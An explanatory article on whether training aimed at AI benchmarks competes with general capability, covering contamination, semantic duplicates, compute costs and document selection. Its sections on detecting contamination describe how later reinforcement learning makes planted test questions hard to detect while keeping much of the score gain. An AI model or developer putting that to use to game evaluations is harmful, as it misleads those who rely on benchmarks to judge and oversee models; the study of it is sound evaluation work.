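# Training for benchmarks and training for general capability: do they compete for compute in frontier AI development?

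## What does a benchmark score measure, and how can training be aimed at it?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks and describes how much now depends on the scores. Companies use them to market new models, and under the EU's AI Act they help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk.

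GSM8K is a benchmark of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, each needing two to eight steps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid people to write the problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. One problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The model writes out its working (8 dozen, so 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6), but the grader checks only the final number, so a model that reaches 6 through bad reasoning still earns the point. The score is the percentage of problems with the right final number.

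For code, a well-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a simple case: the function `kernS`, in the algebra library SymPy, crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives the report and the project's code, and has to edit the code. Hidden tests then decide. Some of them failed before the repair and must now pass; others passed before and must still pass, so that a fix which breaks something else earns nothing. (OpenAI stopped reporting this score in February 2026, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).)

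Both numbers depend on the model and on the test harness, which sets the prompts, tools, number of attempts and time limits. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with the best one. Scores also vary slightly by chance. In his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert put the spread between repeated runs at 0.25 to 1.5 points on most reasoning benchmarks, and advised treating a one-point gap between scores in two press releases as noise.

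### Training stages, training sets and test sets

Developers train a language model in stages, and data that resembles a benchmark can enter at any of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open family of models. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. In mid-training, it learned from 100 billion tokens the team picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A short stage on long documents followed. In post-training, the model imitated worked examples, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and practised by reinforcement learning on tasks such as problems with checkable answers. Each stage has its own training mixture, meaning the set of data sources and each source's share.

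*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states an old rule of machine learning: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." GSM8K follows this rule by setting aside about 7,500 of its problems for training and using the rest to test whether a model can solve problems that were not in its training data. The rule was easy to apply when researchers gave every model the same training data. But a modern language model trains on a large part of the internet, where the test questions are also posted, and an outside examiner cannot check which data was used.

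A test can also lose its independence without any of its questions entering the training data, because developers look at scores while deciding what to do next. Careful teams therefore limit which scores they see during development. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers of Olmo 3's predecessor wanted mid-training to improve GSM8K results, but looked at performance on only 200 of the 1,319 test problems while choosing data. Ettinger and colleagues went further and set aside four whole benchmarks, which they did not run on the Olmo 3 base models until release. A held-out test is one whose questions were used in neither training nor development decisions.

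### Six ways to aim

Suppose that the cookie problem is a GSM8K test question and that a developer wants a higher GSM8K score. From the most direct method to the least, the developer can:

1. Train on the test questions. The cookie problem goes into the training data along with its answer.
2. Train on rewrites of them. Beth becomes Omar and the cookies become bolts, while the steps of the solution stay the same. Such an item is a semantic duplicate: different wording, same lesson.
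3. Train on benchmark-like data, for instance thousands of new word problems in GSM8K's style and at its level, none of them taken from the test.
4. Train on the benchmark's own training split, here the 7,500 problems that its makers published for the purpose.
5. Select ordinary documents for their similarity to the benchmark, so that web pages resembling school arithmetic fill more of the training mixture.
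6. Train several models on whatever data seems best, run GSM8K on all of them, and release the one with the highest score.

Researchers agree that models should not be trained on the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this the most notorious violation of benchmarking rules. It can also happen unintentionally. Heiner (2026), in the conference talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, pointed out that public questions enter the training data with the rest of the web unless a laboratory works to keep them out. The usual safeguard is decontamination, a search for strings of words that appear in both the training data and the test.

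Deliberately rewriting test questions for use in training should be judged the same way as copying them, since the solution reaches the model either way, but it is much harder to detect because a string search misses paraphrases. Honest developers can also train on rewritten test questions by accident. Many now use models to rephrase web text in bulk to get more training data, and the filter can miss a test question that has been rephrased.

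Opinions differ on training with benchmark-like data. TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* calls the practice "not necessarily cheating" but misleading about what a model can do, and mentions reports that companies pay experts large sums to write training examples for particular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the use of task knowledge in training "training on the test task" and say it is "not a malpractice". Even small amounts of such data can affect scores. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining partly because it has "an outsized impact on evaluation results", which would have hidden the effect of their other data sources.

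Using the training split is normal, and Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their own GSM8K baseline on it. Developers of general-purpose models still differ on whether to do it. The OLMo 2 team disclosed that it put the split into its trial mid-training mixtures. Meta ran an experiment and then left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the late-stage data for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that adding the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on them by 24.0% and 6.4% respectively, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Lambert argues that the training problems are good data, so a laboratory that doesn't track those two benchmarks has every reason to use them.

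Developers can aim training at benchmarks through the documents and models they select, though this hardly registers as aiming. Apple researchers selected documents this way explicitly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They measured how similar 10 million web documents were to the training examples of chosen benchmarks, trained a small classifier to predict that similarity, ran it over the whole collection, and by default kept the highest-scoring tenth of the text. They argued that other developers already do something similar by hand when they try a filter, check the benchmarks and adjust. Lambert says that laboratories use benchmark numbers to choose data mixes, training settings and the version to release, that they work on about 50 prioritised tests at a time, and that none of them discloses which public benchmarks it did not target.

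Roughly speaking, training on rewritten test questions counts as misconduct, while training on new questions in the same style is normal practice. This distinction is a poor guide to how much a model has improved. A model trained on 7,500 legitimate problems may learn arithmetic, or it may mostly learn the patterns typical of GSM8K problems.

"Benchmaxxing" is slang for training towards benchmark scores. In *-maxxing*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson (2026) quoted an August 2025 definition of it as adding optimisations that "only impact benchmark results". Writers use the word differently. Heiner uses it for training that departs from what users care about. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, restricts it to synthetic benchmark-like data without test questions, while TechTalks also includes training on the test itself.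 A developer accused of benchmaxxing may therefore be accused of fraud, or of something that most of the industry does openly.

### How far a gain carries

A model that has improved on a benchmark may or may not have improved on anything else. Four distances help to say where a gain stops:

- Unseen questions of the same benchmark: GSM8K problems that appeared in no training data.
- A related benchmark: other mathematics problems, from other writers and in another format.
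- A different domain: from arithmetic to programming, say, or to reading contracts.
- Real use: the work that people bring to the model, with its unclear requests and missing information.

If training raises a model's score on a benchmark's unseen questions but not on related benchmarks, the generalisation is shallow. Ordinary decontamination cannot reveal this, because the model is solving questions it has not seen.

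In the Apple experiments, the gains from targeting one benchmark carried over to a related language test but not to a test of academic knowledge. When the researchers selected training documents for similarity to WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the model scored 75.7 on Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. That matched a model aimed at Lambada itself. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the WinoGrande model scored 27.7, close to the 25 expected from guessing, while a model of the same size aimed at MMLU scored 53.0.

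*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) tested speech recognition models with high scores on two public benchmarks and found that many tended to reproduce the benchmark's official transcript even when the audio contradicted it. These models had learned acoustic cues that identified the benchmark. That improves their scores but doesn't help them transcribe a real meeting, and may make them worse at it.

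It is convenient to write a gain in score as a sum:

ΔS = g + b

Here ΔS is the rise in the benchmark score. The general part, g, is how much the same model's score would rise on an equally difficult held-out test of the same ability. The benchmark-specific part, b, is the rest of the rise, which comes from remembered answers, familiarity with the format, and shortcuts that work only on this test. As an example, three hypothetical models each scored 60 on both tests before further training.

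| Model | Benchmark after | ΔS | g | b | Held-out test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | +15 | +12 | +3 | 72 |
| B | 75 | +15 | +2 | +13 | 62 |
| C | 75 | +15 | −3 | +18 | 57 |

All three developers can announce a 15-point gain, even though Model A is much better at the ability being tested, B is hardly better, and C is slightly worse. The gain combines any change in that ability with improvement specific to the benchmark, and measuring the total more carefully won't separate the two. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) illustrates this with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other by having seen the answer key.

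A held-out test supplies the second equation, provided that it is about as hard as the benchmark and its scores respond to improvement in the same way. A much harder test might show no change for any of the three models, which would make A look as bad as B. The split also depends on how far a gain must carry to count as general. If a gain carries from GSM8K to other mathematics tests but not to programming, it will count as general when the held-out test covers mathematics and as specific when it covers programming.

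Without a matched test, researchers can still look for scores that are inconsistent with a model's other results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model a single number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and uses these to predict each score. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for about 81% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is associated with the company that built the model. For example, Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Such differences are weak evidence of a large b, because a company that concentrates on programming will also build models that really are better at programming.

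### Competing and complementary training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and the budget is finite. Broad training and benchmark-like training compete for compute if moving part of a fixed budget from the first to the second lowers results on held-out tests of other tasks, and they are complementary if it raises those results. The answer can depend on the amount moved, since moving 5% of the budget might help other tasks while moving 50% might hurt them.

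This comparison is stricter than asking whether g is positive. Suppose a month of benchmark-like training raises a model's held-out results by 2 points, and a month of broad training would have raised them by 5. The benchmark-like training improved general capability somewhat, but it still competed with broad training because it replaced training that would have added 3 more points. A developer who compares the model only with its own earlier version will miss this difference.

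The Apple study comes close to a test of this kind, though it used selected documents instead of benchmark-like data. The researchers trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens and changed only how the training documents were selected. Selecting documents for ten standard benchmarks gave an average score of 66.5 on those ten, compared with 64.8 for a widely used general quality filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the same selection averaged 44.2 and the quality filter 46.3, so the narrow targeting competed with performance on other tasks. Selecting for the 39 instead gave 65.0 on the original ten, slightly above the quality filter and well above the 63.3 of a model trained on unfiltered text, so the broad set of targets was complementary to tasks outside it.

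However, the quality filter is an imperfect comparison. Its makers chose it by testing candidate filters on benchmarks, and the 39 tests come from their own evaluation suite. Part of the filter's 2.1-point lead on those tests may come from its having been chosen to raise benchmark scores.

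## What does aiming at benchmarks cost or save in compute?

A common estimate of the compute in a training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training algorithm calculates how to change it. Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count toward their compute.

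Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of word problems in the style of GSM8K. That is a generous amount, since the 7,500 problems in GSM8K's own training split contain perhaps 1.5 million tokens. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the compute used in the original training.

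The gap is just as wide in dollars. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP into dollars using a chip's peak speed (about 10^15 FLOP per second for the Nvidia H800), the fraction of that speed that training achieves, and the chip's hourly rent. At 25% of peak speed and $2 an hour, both within the paper's assumed ranges, the main run costs about $14 million and the fine-tuning about $95.

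Supervised tuning for one benchmark takes almost no compute from other training. Lambert estimated that laboratories work on about 50 prioritised tests at a time, and tuning for all 50 in this way would take one part in 3,000 of the main run's compute. The tuned model may still get worse at other tasks, but that would be because fine-tuning damaged its existing abilities rather than because other training lost compute.

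Work aimed at benchmarks could more plausibly displace work on general capability in reinforcement learning (RL), the mid-training mixture, the experiments before a final run, and the budgets for staff and RL environments.

### Reinforcement learning

In RL, the model attempts each task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into generating the attempts, updating the model, and running the grader, which may itself be a large model. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and updating the model on the same tokens takes another 6.

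If the 70-billion-parameter model makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 20,000 tokens in each, the task takes 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP, ignoring the grader. One pass through 85,000 such tasks takes 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1% of the main run, and ten passes take about 10%. The share of chip time is probably larger, because generating text leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. For this reason, Denain and Wu assume that RL runs at a lower fraction of peak speed than pretraining.

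Published figures for post-training compute have risen quickly. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours that DeepSeek used to train the model, or about 0.2%. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, and argued that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little compute at this stage. (The 85,000 tasks in the illustration are prompts that DeepSeek generated for V3.2's post-training.) Ettinger and colleagues report that post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 9 of 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Those 9 days include repeated runs to find good settings.

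Cursor, which makes a code editor, has the highest share. It put 85% of the compute for its coding model Composer 2.5 into further training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Because Cursor works in one field and started from another company's model, its share is weak evidence about developers who pretrain their own models.

None of these numbers shows how much of the practice was on tasks that resemble benchmarks. DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search by agents, and used their output to train the final model. Those areas cover much of what public benchmarks test and much of what customers pay for.

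A large RL share need not be a mistake either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted scaling laws to small models and estimated that the best share for RL rises from about 20% of compute at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Near the optimum, moving a few per cent of the budget either way hardly changes the reward. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which uses a much simplified mathematical model, also gives pretraining the largest share, but its best RL share rises with the budget and then falls. Their results therefore differ on what happens as budgets grow, and both are very far from frontier training. The scaling study also judges each split by the reward earned in RL, so it doesn't show whether the gains carry over to other tasks.

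### Mid-training and experiments

Mid-training as a whole takes little compute compared with pretraining. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues ran two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each and merged the results. This took about 1.5 days, compared with about 44 days for pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens.

Benchmark-like data competes with other data for space in the mixture. If it makes up a tenth of a 100-billion-token mixture, it takes 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of all the tokens in training. But those tokens are also a tenth of the stage that the developer relies on to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and they displace other data that serves those purposes. The compute formula counts all tokens equally, so it will understate the effect of this displacement if late, carefully chosen tokens matter more than average ones.

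Experiments use far more compute than mid-training. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their spending in stock market filings, and the estimates for them are 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models, and other research.

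These estimates are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about its video model Hailuo 02, which might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%. The estimates also measure spending rather than FLOP. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

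Spending on compute outside the final training run has kept growing. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Denain and Wu's analysis, estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. It argues that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run, but probably more in total, including experiments.

Much of this work consists of training small models on competing data mixtures and comparing them on benchmarks. Going by the grid of model sizes and token counts in the Apple study of document selection, its 500 or so small models together took roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about four times as much as its largest single model. Such experiments can find data that is better for every purpose or data that suits the benchmarks, and the total compute doesn't show which they found.

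Evaluation takes compute too. Ettinger and colleagues found that testing intermediate versions of their model took a larger share of post-training compute than it had before. If the 70-billion-parameter model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning on each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, one test takes about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Running 50 benchmarks of that size on 100 versions of the model takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than 400 times the compute used to fine-tune for one benchmark in the first example, but only 0.3% of the main run.

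### Environments and staff

RL also needs tasks, and developers pay people to build them. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories. One common kind of environment is a code repository with a bug and a set of failing tests, the same form that SWE-bench Verified uses. Others replicate websites or office software and require the model to find a listing or build a spreadsheet table.

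Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, or $20,000 in rare cases. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a good copy of a product like Slack perhaps $300,000, but one copy can support hundreds of tasks. According to SemiAnalysis, laboratories have outsourced much of this work because copying websites is slow, routine engineering.

The biggest figure is for planned spending. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research and development compute in 2026 and conclude that compute spending will still be far larger than environment spending. The gap is smaller when the plan is compared with Anthropic's own research and development compute in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at $4.1 billion.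 But Anthropic's costs have grown a lot since then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026 alone.

The purchase price also leaves out the compute for training on the tasks. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates this at about $2,400 per task. If tasks cost $1,000 on average, a billion dollars buys a million of them, and training on them all takes another $2.4 billion of compute. Unlike the $95 of fine-tuning, that would displace a significant amount of other work. Some of the compute would also be wasted, because the model learns nothing from a task when its attempts all fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time.

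Not all of this spending is on benchmarks. The interviewees saw office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, as a major area of growth, and some said coding tasks were moving away from the SWE-bench format towards the way engineers work. But the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. The share of the market that resembles benchmarks is unknown.

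Skilled people may be scarcer than chips for producing training tasks. Interviewees described quality control and the management of task writers as the main bottleneck. An expert who spends a month writing competition mathematics tasks can't spend that month writing tasks about contracts. Staff costs are smaller than compute costs but not negligible. Epoch AI lists $48 million for staff and $142 million for research and development compute at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025. The corresponding figures at Z.ai for the first half of that year are $72 million and $183 million.

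### Benchmark-targeted ranking

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that aiming at benchmarks can also save compute. The Apple researchers' method, benchmark-targeted ranking, selects documents by their similarity to benchmark training examples. An embedding model turns each example and each sampled web document into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar numbers. The method then ranks all the sampled documents by their similarity to each example, and a document's score is its best rank for any example. A classifier trained to tell the top tenth of these documents from the rest then filters the whole collection.

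Scoring each page by its best rank favours a page that closely matches one science question over one that loosely resembles hundreds. In a smaller trial, models averaged 62.2 on the ten standard benchmarks with this method and 58.2 when the score rewarded average relevance.

The gains seem to come from relevant text and not from leaked answers. The selected pages are not copies of the questions, since even top-ranked documents had a similarity of about 0.5 to the nearest example, where identical texts score 1. Scores barely changed when the selection targeted the test questions instead of the training examples (62.4 against 62.3), or when the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the tests. They removed these documents only from DCLM-RefinedWeb, one of the study's two web collections. They didn't decontaminate the other, Nemotron-CC, because it includes 1.9 trillion tokens of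 machine-rephrased text.

To see whether the benefit lasts as models grow, the researchers trained more than 500 models on 11 versions of the data. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens, with compute budgets of roughly 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. The researchers then fitted curves that predict benchmark score from compute.

They state the result as a compute multiplier. If one training method reaches a given score with 10^21 FLOP and another needs 2.1 × 10^21, the first has a multiplier of 2.1 over the second. The published multipliers are averages over the range of scores that both methods reached.

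When the researchers aimed the selection at the ten benchmarks and tested on the same ten, the headline compute multiplier was 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, a widely used quality filter. The multiplier was 1.8 on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. Over unfiltered text, it was 4.7 on both. If the 2.1 multiplier held for the 70-billion-parameter example, the developer could reach the same scores on those ten tests with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^24. That saving is almost 80,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning.

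The compute saving applies to the tests the developer aimed at. The table gives compute multipliers over unfiltered text on DCLM-RefinedWeb, and average scores on the 39 other benchmarks for larger models trained with 6 × 10^22 FLOP. ARC-Easy has school science questions, and PIQA has questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Document selection | Multiplier, ten benchmarks | ARC-Easy | PIQA | Score on the 39 others |
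|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 44.2 |
| Quality filter | 2.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 46.3 |
| Aimed at the 39 | 3.1 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 46.4 |
| Aimed at the ten | 4.7 | 17.9 | 9.7 | 44.2 |

The model aimed at the ten benchmarks did no better on the other 39 than a model trained on unfiltered text, so its almost fivefold saving in compute applied only to the ten. On the arithmetic and logic tests among the 39, it scored 20.8, below the unfiltered model's 22.5. The ten benchmarks contain little mathematics, so a filter built from them does not specifically select for it. The loss was smaller on Nemotron-CC, where the model aimed at the ten averaged 48.5 on the other tests, above the 45.0 for unfiltered text but below the 50.4 for the quality filter.

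Aiming at the 39 benchmarks and testing on the ten worked better. The compute multiplier over unfiltered text was 3.1 on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 3.0 on Nemotron-CC, compared with 2.6 and 1.9 for the quality filter. These averages include some losses. On PIQA, a model aimed at the 39 needed about twice the compute of one trained on unfiltered text. Increasing the number of target benchmarks from one to five didn't improve scores on the ten, but adding more, up to 39, raised them steadily.

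The best strictness of the filter depended on compute. On Nemotron-CC, keeping only the top 3% of the text worked best below about 10^21 FLOP, and keeping the top 10% worked best around 10^22. The fitted rule is

F ≈ 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the compute in FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute thus multiplies the best share by about 1.8. The researchers suggest that small models need carefully selected text, while large ones can learn from noisier and more varied text. A shortage of data can't explain the pattern, because no model saw the same document twice. Model size does seem to matter, because the shift towards lighter filtering was much slower when they held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only added tokens.

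They hope that lighter filtering and varied targets could together remove the conflict between specialized and general ability at large scale, but this is a guess about models far bigger than theirs. Extending the Nemotron-CC rule to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP puts the best share of text to keep at about 63%, so targeting would hardly restrict the training data. The rule they fitted on DCLM-RefinedWeb gives about 18%, which would still mean discarding most of the text.

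The largest models in the study had about 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about a hundredth of the compute in the 70-billion-parameter example and a fiftieth of the 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP that *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates for training DeepSeek-V3. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 3,000 times the compute of the largest Apple run, though OpenAI divided the money among several models.

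A frontier developer would also run short of text. The top tenth of Nemotron-CC holds about 630 billion tokens, so a 15-trillion-token run would have to repeat it about 24 times, but the study's scaling curves assume unlimited fresh data. The study also did not test whether the advantage survives post-training, where a developer can teach many of the same skills directly.

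## What happens when test questions, or rewrites of them, are in the training data?

Adding test questions to the training data barely lengthens a training run, but it can raise the benchmark score a lot. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated a model to measure the increase. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to reason at length by imitating worked solutions from stronger models. They did this with three training sets and tested the resulting models on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

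| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5 |
| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2 |

The test questions added 10.8 points over the clean baseline. That is more than half the gain from the 1.2 million clean examples, with about one-ninetieth as many examples. The gain varied by benchmark. The score rose from 21.7 to 40.0 on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, but stayed at 77.5 on the easier AMC 2023.

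### Test questions in released models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for the same thing in four public base models (models released before post-training). The researchers gave each model five solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model continues whatever pattern it sees, so it then writes more questions in the same format. The researchers counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer word for word, and neither was in the prompt.

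Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 80% of GSM8K. It wrote out some HumanEval problems in their test-set order and kept a typo ("examble") from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. The test files have been public for years, so we should expect a few leaks in any model trained on the web. ERNIE's rate suggests that its training data contained whole test sets, probably many times over, but doesn't show whether anyone included them deliberately.

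The researchers then recomputed the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's score across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points. This correction is too harsh because it assumes that a model could have solved none of the leaked questions by itself. It cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score, for example, from 91 to 17. The 16.6-point drop is therefore an upper limit on what the detected leaks contributed. It doesn't include any contribution from leaks that the model didn't recite.

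Hidden tests can leak into training data, just as questions can. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent tasks to do on a computer's command line and grades the result with tests the agent can't see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When researchers had Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. This is weak evidence on its own, because harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges. A comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, is stronger evidence. According to an automatic judge, K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule while solving nine of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on one.

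### Detecting contamination from the outside

Reciting whole test questions is an obvious sign that a model was trained on them, but a model can also benefit from training on questions it doesn't recite. Most detectors therefore measure confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer, on the assumption that a model will be more confident on questions it has practised.

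Wang and colleagues trained models on half the questions in each benchmark, then tested how well ten detectors could distinguish those questions from the other half. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random question from the trained half as more likely to have been in the training data than a random question from the other half, so 50% is no better than chance.

Right after the contaminated training, the best detector reached 89%. It compares the model's confidence with that of a reference model trained on similar data. The researchers then trained the contaminated model further with reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems that included no test questions. The best detector fell to 80% after 64 steps and 72% after 156. A simpler detector that uses only the model's confidence fell from 75% to 61% and then 51%.

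The contaminated model's lead over a clean one also shrank, from 8.8 points before reinforcement learning to 5.0 points after a short run of it. A developer who contaminates a model early and then trains it in the usual way could therefore keep much of the benefit while the contamination becomes harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues traced the fading to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning algorithms that limits how much one update can change the model's probabilities. When they removed the limit, the simple detector lost about 2 points instead of 14. They argue that clipped training raises confidence more on the unpractised questions, which have more room for improvement in confidence, and so closes the gap that detectors rely on. The effect varies by subject. On law, history and similar questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the simple detector still reached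 89% after reinforcement learning.

Detection worked worst when contamination was the last stage of training for models that could already reason well. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 11.8 points on average, yet the detector that had reached 89% scored only between 52% and 66% across four such models. The models had become more confident by a similar amount on the half of each benchmark they had trained on and the half they had not. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models learn a way of reasoning that carries over to similar questions, whereas older models would have memorised particular answers. If so, a detector that compares the two halves will miss contamination that helps with both.

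### Rewritten questions in Olmo 3's training data

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for test questions. Ettinger and colleagues published the training data for Olmo 3. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched that data for semantic duplicates of test items. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

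The researchers took a random 1% of the pretraining and mid-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They measured similarity with an embedding model, as in the Apple study. For each problem, they found the most similar 0.1% of items in each of five datasets and passed 100 of those to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which judged whether each one duplicated the problem. The larger Gemini 3 Pro then checked the matches Flash had accepted.

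The search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

One MBPP problem is to find the stretch of a string of 0s and 1s in which the 0s outnumber the 1s by the most. In 1000110, that is 000, with a difference of 3. Its duplicate in the post-training data requires finding the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list. The first problem becomes the second if you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, which is how MBPP's own solution works. The two texts share hardly any phrases, so a search for matching strings would miss the duplicate.

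As in this example, the problem statements differed and only the algorithm was the same in 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs. Plain paraphrases in the same language made up 10% and 19%, respectively. It is debatable whether pairs that share only an algorithm should count as contamination, since much of programming is applying known algorithms to new problems. MBPP is also very elementary. One of its problems is to compute the volume of a sphere, and the search matched it with a one-line function that does this. Any large collection of code will contain such a function, so the 100% figure partly reflects how basic the benchmark is.

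Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and their judge missed some duplicates. On hand-labelled pairs, the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces cases in which the training problem was a broader version of the test problem, but it also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. With 100 candidates per problem in each dataset, a few false matches would be enough to give a problem "at least one duplicate", so the main figures depend on how many false matches the second judge caught.

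Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of test questions. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles of the "who owns the zebra?" kind, and at least 49.5% of them were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Olmo 3 Instruct's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. However, the previous training stage had raised the score by 10.4 points without any copies, so some of the 4.5-point rise may be ordinary improvement.

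Standard decontamination removes very few semantic duplicates. The researchers ran published filters on the pairs they had confirmed:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4's | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

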